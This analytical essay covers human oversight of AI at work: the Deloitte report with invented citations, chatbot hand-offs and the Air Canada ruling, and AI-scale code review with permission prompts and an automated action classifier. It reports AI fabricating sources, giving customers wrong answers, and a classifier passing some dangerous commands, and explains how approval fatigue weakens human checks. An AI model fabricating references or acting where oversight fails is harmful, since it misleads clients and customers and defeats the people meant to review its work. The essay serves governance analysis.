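In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The 237-page final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books that do not exist.

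Deloitte said in a letter, which the Department of Finance (2025) later released, that the client had assessed and approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing computer code. It said its team had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own assistant just before delivery to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. A language model can invent missing details when it completes a citation, which made this seemingly clerical work risky.

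At least two groups looked at the report before publication. Deloitte says its whole team had training in responsible AI use, including the importance of checking outputs against source material, and that its review corrected some errors but missed others. The client also looked at the footnotes. Emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that three days before delivery an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues", including three links that led to missing pages. But testing links could not expose every invented source, since the nonexistent book in footnote 2 of the final report had no link.

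Chris Rudge, an outsider who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found the errors and told Fortune (2025) that he had alerted the media to "fabricated references". Letters and emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that a journalist sent the department a list of them on 22 August. The legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford had confirmed that two books cited under her name did not exist. On 27 August, the journalist asked about a quotation from a "Justice Davis". The judge's name was Davies, and the court orders contained neither the words nor the paragraphs that Deloitte had cited.

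Another reference gave the wrong title for a real article by Terry Carney. According to the academic's complaint, Deloitte cited the article to support a software design principle, although it argues against excessive conditions on welfare. A reviewer who only checked that Carney had published something in that journal would have accepted the reference.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its client knew the cause of the errors. The client disputed this, writing that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but never mentioned that AI was responsible, and had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm maintains that the corrections do not change its findings or recommendations. That may be true of the code analysis,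 but the client warned that the errors risked undermining the credibility of the whole review.

Deloitte repaid the last instalment of its contract, A$97,587. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* criticises the refund as less than a quarter of the contract. Taxpayers paid the other A$342,000 or so, and also paid for the hours officials spent checking footnotes one by one after the story broke. The corrected report of October 2025 needed correcting again in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that officials were also reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers, which could affect its future work.

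### Adding a checkpoint to an empty box

**A list of permitted uses** works best if it describes what the assistant may change. The Australian department had approved AI for code analysis, but the problem arose in a task that nobody had thought risky. A rule that an assistant may rearrange a citation but never supply a missing part would have covered that task. VA could let clinicians use a chatbot to reword notes they have written, and require the same safeguards as for the scribe when the chatbot drafts a note from a transcript. But if a list bans too much, staff may turn to chatbots on their own phones, where the employer has even less control.

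**Disclosure** should be specific enough to show reviewers what to check. "AI completed the citations" would have helped Deloitte's client more than "Deloitte used AI". If text kept a tag when a clinician copied it from the chat window into a patient's record, VA could find every note written with a faulty prompt. Without such a tag, disclosure depends on the honesty of staff, who may stay silent if they fear punishment. VA's planned penalties could therefore undermine its plan to collect more error reports unless it protects people who report their own mistakes.

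Checking sources takes little time relative to the harm it can prevent. The Deloitte report had at least 138 footnotes. Spending five minutes on each would have taken less than 12 hours, which is little for a contract of that size. The checker has to confirm that the source exists and read enough of it to see whether it supports the sentence.

Incident reporting should include errors that staff catch in time, because these reveal a faulty prompt before it harms anyone. A useful report records the prompt, the output, the tool and its version, how someone noticed the error, and whether anyone had already relied on the output. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommend voluntary, blinded reporting of AI-related safety events. Reports may increase because staff are noticing more errors, so an office also needs random checks to estimate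 the error rate.

These reports have to go to **a named owner** who can act on them. If a shared VA prompt keeps dropping allergies from summaries, each clinician who notices can correct only her own note. The owner could withdraw the prompt, warn everyone who had used it and have the affected records checked. For a consultant's report, the owner would be an official who withholds the final payment until someone has opened the sources.

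## Customer-service assistants that hand over to a person

Companies mainly use AI in customer service either as a copilot that suggests replies to an employee, who decides what to send, or as an assistant that answers customers itself and passes some of them to an employee. With the second kind, a customer may act on a wrong answer before anyone at the company has read it. Unlike in Caddy's original design, no supervisor approves each reply, so preventing harm depends largely on escalating the right cases in time.

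### Suggested replies help new staff most

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a copilot that suggested replies to 5,172 support agents for a business software company. It ran on GPT-3, which is now several generations old. With the copilot, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. Customers also asked for a supervisor less often. The most skilled agents gained little and the quality of their conversations fell slightly, yet they followed the suggestions more over time.

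*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in a randomised trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in early 2024. All 5,940 agents had been in the job for less than a year. The copilot drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat, and agents with access used its drafts in about a fifth of their chats. Their customers gave slightly higher ratings but were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The copilot helped agents explain what Alibaba's rules allowed, but gave them no new power to solve problems.

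Among the fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings, access to the copilot raised ratings by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Among the top fifth, ratings fell by 0.28 points and repeat contacts rose slightly. The top agents used the copilot least, so blind trust is an unlikely cause. They spent longer away in other chats when they used it, and Ni and colleagues suspect that it disrupted their routines. Luck may also explain part of the split, because unusually good or bad ratings tend to drift back towards the average. A comparison with equally rated agents in the control group should remove this effect, but 0.81 points is a surprisingly large gain from a tool that the lowest-rated agents used in 39% of their chats.

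### What triggers a hand-off

An assistant that answers customers itself needs conditions for escalation, and each kind can fail.

| Trigger | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | The software does not recognise the request, or the customer has no reason to ask because a wrong answer looks right |
| The topic is on a list, such as fraud or bereavement | The customer uses unexpected words or changes the subject halfway through |
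| The software's confidence is low | The model is confident and wrong |
| Several attempts have failed | The software takes a bad answer for a success, or the customer gives up before the limit |
| The customer seems distressed or vulnerable | The customer stays polite, or the software reacts only once they are angry |

A calm customer who has just lost a relative and asks about a refund may trigger only the topic list. Lower thresholds catch more of these cases but lengthen the queue, so an urgent case may wait behind unnecessary ones. The right threshold depends on the possible harm, so a medical chatbot should escalate on much weaker signs than one that tracks parcels.

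A company can test its handover triggers by reading a random sample of chats that never reached a person and counting how many should have.

### Late hand-offs at Alibaba

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, measured what happened after different triggers for handing a chat to a person. In August 2024, Alibaba let an AI answer some routine chats for 302 randomly chosen service workers, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. Each AI chat had a worker on the loop, who could take over at any time. Software also escalated a chat if the problem went beyond the AI's abilities or the customer's messages showed frustration.

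Average ratings fell by 0.41 points out of five across all the chats that the AI was allowed to handle. The number of customers who made contact again about the same issue within seven days did not clearly change. The researchers then compared 11,069 of the AI's chats with similar chats that people had handled from the start. The table converts their logarithmic estimates of chat length into percentages.

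| Why a worker took over | Share of AI chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 9% | 50% longer | 6 points higher | 0.93 lower |
| Worker decided to step in | 12% | 10% longer | 3 points lower (uncertain) | 0.52 lower |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

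The frustration alerts tended to come late in the chat. Workers who took over after a frustration alert sent fewer messages and offered weaker solutions than after other escalations, though they showed as much empathy. Wang and colleagues think that workers try less hard when a chat already seems lost, and that stepping in earlier would help. Pay may also have contributed. Workers could earn a quality bonus on their ordinary chats, but the paper describes pay for chats open to the AI as depending on volume, which gives workers little reason to spend longer calming an angry customer.

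The comparison probably exaggerates the damage in the frustrated chats. The researchers matched chats by how they began, so they compared chats in which the customer had become frustrated with chats in which many customers had not. The same bias should have made the chats that nobody took over look better, because those presumably went smoothly. Customers still rated them 0.86 points lower, which makes that result more worrying, although only about one chat in six received a rating.

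Alibaba could set the alert to respond to milder frustration. It could also assign supervision to specialists, who might notice trouble sooner, but that could lose a benefit of having the same workers supervise the AI and handle their own chats. Workers who did both switched away from their own chats less often, and customers rated those chats slightly higher.

### What a hand-off has to carry

In an example chat from the Alibaba paper, a customer had paid 653 for an order but received a refund of only 598. The AI replied that the refund had gone through successfully. A worker then took over, asked the customer to confirm the order number, and found that a service fee was still refundable.

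- **The transcript** saves the customer from explaining everything again. A summary is quicker to read but can have gaps, like the asylum summaries, so the employee needs both.
- **The identity checks already done** should include how the assistant made them. An order number may be enough to discuss a delivery, but not to change a bank account.
- **Any promises**, such as a refund or a deadline, let the employee honour or correct what the assistant told the customer.
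- **The reason for escalation** helps the employee choose how to begin. A customer with an unusual request needs an answer, while one who has received three wrong answers probably needs an apology first.

The employee also needs the authority to solve the problem. If she can only repeat the policy the assistant already quoted, the customer gains nothing by waiting to speak to her.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

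The best-known legal case about a customer-service chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada. According to the decision, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel.

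Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. There is no evidence that she discussed applying for it after travel. If she had been able to see the chatbot's promise, she could at least have corrected it before Moffatt bought the return ticket five days later. Moffatt applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay, even though an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

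Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It also argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that its terms of carriage ruled out the claim. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the first argument "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

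Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers do not have to check one part of a website against another. He rejected the airline's argument about its terms because it had not supplied them.

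Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 including interest and fees. (Rivers seems to have made two addition errors of C$10 each, both in the airline's favour. By his own figures, the damages should have been C$670.88.)

The decision clearly states that a company is as responsible for its chatbot as for any other page on its website. Its legal weight is limited because the tribunal is not a court (Business Law Today) and hears only claims of up to C$5,000 (Lerners' *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*). It also leaves several questions open, including whether a company can recover its losses from the chatbot's supplier. A company that had tested and monitored its chatbot might argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a prominent warning or a properly documented contract term might help its defence. A customer could hardly rely on an obviously absurd offer.

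Moffatt could prove what the chatbot had promised because they had kept a screenshot. A customer without one would depend on the company's logs.

### Klarna's return to human agents

In 2024 Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, said that its customer-service assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in a month, did the work of 700 employees and led to 25% fewer repeat inquiries than human agents, according to Sumability's *Klarna's AI Assistant Handles 2.3M Customer Chats, Cutting Work of 700 Employees*. The comparison of repeat inquiries is biased towards the assistant if it received the easier questions.

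Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that service quality declined and customers became dissatisfied. In May 2025, Klarna said it had gone back to hiring human agents. In its first-quarter results that year, the company nevertheless said that satisfaction had remained steady and that service costs per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 in two years (CX Dive, 2025). Both accounts could be true, because an average can hide poor service in difficult cases. In Alibaba's trial, the average rating across all chats did not clearly change, even though ratings fell sharply in the small share of chats open to the AI.

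Klarna kept using the assistant. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, claimed that it did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million, according to the Global Payroll Association's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). These are Klarna's own figures. The first measures workload, and neither shows how many customers received a correct answer.

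Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* reports that Siemiatkowski planned to use people for "VIP service" and leave easy questions to AI. Someone struggling to repay a debt may need a person more than a premium customer does, yet be less likely to reach one if access depends on a customer's value to the company.

### Chats closed without a person

Companies often want to know what share of chats their assistant closes without handing over to a person. The figure is easy to collect and closely related to staff costs, but a customer who gives up counts as a success, and so does one who leaves with a wrong answer, as Moffatt did.

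Suppose an assistant handles 1,000 chats and closes 700 of them by itself. If 80 of those 700 customers gave up, 100 came back with the same problem and 40 left with a wrong answer, the assistant solved 480 problems. Its success rate is 48%, although the company could advertise 70%. If the company then hides the button for reaching a person and another 100 customers give up, the advertised rate rises to 80%, but the assistant still solves 480 problems.

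Suppliers may also have an incentive to limit handovers. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person finishes. Its clients avoid paying for failed automation, but Zendesk earns more when fewer customers reach a person.

Repeat contacts are a better measure if the company counts them across chat, phone and email over a long enough period. Moffatt applied for the refund six days after the chat, so a three-day window would have missed the problem. A low rate of repeat contacts is not enough on its own to show that problems were solved, because customers who give up also do not come back.

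Finding wrong answers requires a separate check, in which someone compares a sample of replies with the company's rules. If one chat in 500 concerns bereavement, a random sample of 400 would contain fewer than one such chat on average. Rare but sensitive topics therefore need their own samples.

Companies should measure the time to reach a person from the customer's first request and include people who left the queue. Counting only those who got through can make the wait look quite short even when it is so long that most people hang up.

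### The right to reach a person

California will soon limit that waiting time by law. Under Assembly Bill 1609, in force from 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue must offer customers a simple way to request a person during business hours. According to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*, they must make a good-faith effort to connect the customer within 15 minutes or, within one business day, provide an appointment. Once connected, a customer should not wait more than 15 minutes at a time or an hour in total. A business must also disclose that its chatbot is not human if customers could reasonably be misled.

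Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026) lists exemptions for patient care in hospitals and for consumer reporting agencies. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law directly, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. National Law Review adds that customers may still be able to sue under California's unfair competition law.

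CalChamber (2026), which led a coalition of businesses against the bill, argued that time limits would rush agents, cause errors and compromise data security. Agents could well make such errors if a company judged them only by the 15-minute limit. But the law allows appointments and does not penalise a company that misses the limit despite a reasonable effort, so companies need not push staff to end calls early. This flexibility has a drawback for customers, since a next-day appointment is little use to a traveller whose flight leaves in an hour.

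New York City proposed a rule on 20 October 2026 that would require businesses to let customers reach a person with a single button or command and to keep records of automated interactions for three years, according to PYMNTS. Those records could help customers who did not take a screenshot. The rule would also bar businesses from blaming the technology for unlawful conduct, according to Under30CEO's *AI Customer Service Rules*. That would rule out a defence like Air Canada's.

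Rights like these are separate from the GDPR's right to human intervention, which covers significant automated decisions rather than ordinary questions to a company. These rights mainly help customers who know they need a person. Moffatt had no reason to ask for one, because the chatbot's wrong answer was clear and polite.

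## Coding assistants and the limits of code review

A customer-service chatbot's answer reaches the customer at once, but a change to software must normally pass several checks before customers use it. Programmers introduced these checks long before language models existed, because people write faulty code too. AI has greatly increased the amount of code they must cover.

### From an edit to a release

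Suppose a developer at an online shop changes how the checkout calculates delivery charges. She edits a copy of the code and saves her work as commits, small bundles of changes that she can undo later. Then she opens a pull request to have colleagues check the change and merge it into the main code. Automated tests place trial orders and compare the totals with the expected ones. A reviewer reads the change, comments on it and approves it. The shop then releases it to a few customers, watches for errors and restores the old version if something breaks. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence at the company that owns Facebook.

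AI can take part in most of these steps. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as the developer types, an interactive agent edits files alongside her, and an autonomous agent takes a task and returns a finished pull request. In the last case, she may be the first person to read code submitted under her name. Other AI tools review pull requests.

Tests and rollback give software companies an advantage over clinics and benefits offices. A clinic can't try out a drafted reply on a thousand patients overnight, or take it back once a parent has acted on it. Still, a test covers only what somebody thought to check, and an agent that gets the delivery rules wrong can write the same mistake into both the code and its tests. Rollback restores the old code but doesn't refund overcharged customers or recover leaked passwords.

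### Twice as many changes, fewer comments

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
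|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI does not account for all of that increase. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months and attributed an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use. They are more confident that AI use raised output than they are about the size of the effect.

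The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting. A reviewer may approve a change without commenting because a careful reading found nothing wrong. But the changes were also longer, so if reviewers' total time stayed the same, they had less than a third as much time per line. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total also grew, the number of such pull requests increased about ninefold.

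Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than similar ones by the same developer. That time includes waiting, so it does not show that reviewers read them more carefully. Changes that received written comments were still slower in 2026 than before the surge. The company kept up by letting more changes bypass the human review queue.

### Why a flat revert rate proves little

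The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly at the company. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They also describe the share of pull requests merged as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%.

Engineers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change. Suppose 2% of changes are faulty enough to revert and engineers notice half of them, so the revert rate is 1%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 4%, but engineers notice only a quarter of the faulty changes because they now read less of the code, the revert rate is still 1%.

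Engineers can also repair a fault with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times as AI use grew, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The researchers could not tell whether these fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones, although developers were not disproportionately likely to open a fix soon after an AI-authored change. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. Even if the rate is steady, customers experience more failures as the number of changes grows.

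### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and reviewing code. Autocomplete raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only 30%. That figure excludes any effect from autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves, so the fairest comparison is 140% more commits with 30% more releases.

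Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the work people still do after the code is written. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review, test and release it. Part of the gap could simply be that each release now contains more commits. Review is also only one possible bottleneck. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four.

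Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people on the later stages, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

### A queue that grows by 50 changes a day

A hypothetical company has ten reviewers who each spend two hours a day on reviews, or 1,200 minutes in total. At 12 minutes per change, they can handle 100 changes a day. AI then raises the number of changes arriving each day to 150, and the company does not add reviewers.

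The backlog grows by 50 a day and reaches 500 after two working weeks. A developer who submits a change at that point waits five working days for a review. To stop the backlog from growing, reviewers have to cut their time per change by a third, to eight minutes. To clear it within another two weeks, they would have to handle 200 changes a day at six minutes each.

Suppose that one change in ten is faulty, that a 12-minute review misses 30% of the faulty changes, and that reviewers catch the same fraction of the undetected ones each minute. The miss rate after t minutes is then 0.3^(t/12).

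| | 100 a day | 150 a day | 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per change | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Faulty changes received | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 45% | 55% |
| Faulty changes merged | 3 | about 7 | about 11 |

If reviewers handle 50% more changes without more review time, more than twice as many faulty changes get through. The company could avoid this by adding ten hours of review time a day, perhaps from the time AI saves on writing code.

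It could also use selective review and let automated checks approve the 50 changes that look safest, which would leave reviewers 12 minutes for each of the others. Even if the automated checks caught nothing, this would beat eight-minute reviews of everything as long as at most three of the 15 faulty changes were among those 50.

### What automated reviewers catch

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on past code changes with known bugs. On open-source code, the best reviewer identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five top-ranked comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people discovered only afterwards. An AI reviewer could therefore catch many bugs that people miss, but it would also miss about a fifth of those that people catch, which is a good reason to use both.

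The best score had been 47.7% about five months earlier, so these figures will soon be out of date. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the wider project. The AI reviewers also did worse on large changes and sometimes relied on a misleading description of what a change did. An AI author may well have written that description. The test counts only bugs that a person eventually found and does not penalize false alarms.

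Using human and AI reviewers together may not combine their strengths. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and did not save them time.

### Permission prompts and approval fatigue

Code review comes too late to prevent some of the harm a coding agent can do. An agent may delete files, install software or send data elsewhere while it works, so many agents ask the user for permission before they act. This puts the user in the loop for each action, perhaps hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about the company's own coding agent, describes how people then stop paying close attention to what they approve, and calls this "approval fatigue".

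Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, which suggests that they pay more attention when questions are rarer and each covers more of the work.

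In a direct test, Anthropic also showed 1,053 paid testers a prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. The command would not actually have run. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which checks whether an action is destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, blocked 89% of the same commands.

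In August 2026, Anthropic made this classifier the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Actions it classifies as safe now go ahead without a prompt, and the agent goes back to asking the user after repeated blocks. This shifts the user's role from approving actions (human-in-the-loop) to supervising the agent (human-on-the-loop).

The case for the change is that the prompts provided little protection. Many users had already switched them off, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with no permission checks. A classifier is not subject to fatigue, and it leaves people with fewer questions, which they may answer more carefully.

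One argument against relying on the classifier is that it let through 11% of dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that it may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or it has too little information about the setting. A developer may know that a folder with a dull name holds the only copy of a customer's data. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where they had no such knowledge and nothing to lose, so the test may understate how well developers protect their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing.

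The testers refused only six of the 116 commands the classifier allowed, so adding their judgement to the classifier's would have helped very little. But they answered those prompts among many routine ones. People who saw only a few prompts, each for a serious action, might do much better. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Fewer interruptions also mean more code to review. Anthropic says business users of the new mode produce about 25% more pull requests.

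### Who answers for a merged change

A company is responsible to its customers for its software, no matter who or what wrote it. Inside the company, the developer who submits a change is usually responsible for its content, the reviewer for approving it, and the on-call team for restoring service if it fails. An AI assistant weakens this arrangement if the developer submits code she doesn't understand and the reviewer assumes she does.

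One response is to require approval from a more senior engineer. After outages on Amazon's retail website in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had no such requirement, that only one of the incidents was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. However, Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* notes that internal documents had linked a "trend of incidents" to AI-assisted changes.

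Such a rule would have experienced reviewers check the code, but they would become a bottleneck, as Caddy's supervisors did. Where AI helps with nearly every change, the label "AI-assisted" no longer distinguishes risky changes from the rest.

Meta sets the level of review for each code change by risk, using a model that scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people can go live before human review, and some of those never get a human review. A change qualifies only if its author belongs to an on-call rotation, the code doesn't fall under financial-reporting rules, and an AI reviewer finds no sign of risk.

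If a standard set of instructions has a good record, changes that an AI agent produces from it can qualify for approval more easily, up to the safest 50%. This graduated autonomy can be withdrawn, because the instructions must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days. People can still reject an approved change during a short delay before it is merged.

The system has merged more than 331,000 changes. Adams and colleagues report that the changes it reviewed had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the incident rate. Much of that difference must come from selection. In their example, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. At that accuracy, the remaining 90% would cause incidents at about a fourteenth of the risky group's rate even without review. Meta could measure what human review adds by sending a random half of the eligible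 changes to people and comparing the incidents that follow. The system does up to 25,000 reviews a day, which is enough for this comparison.

Unlike a code change that a person wrote but nobody reviewed, a change that an agent wrote and software approved has no human author who can explain it. The people who can answer for it are those who allowed the agent's instructions into the system and set the risk threshold, so the company should record their names with the change.
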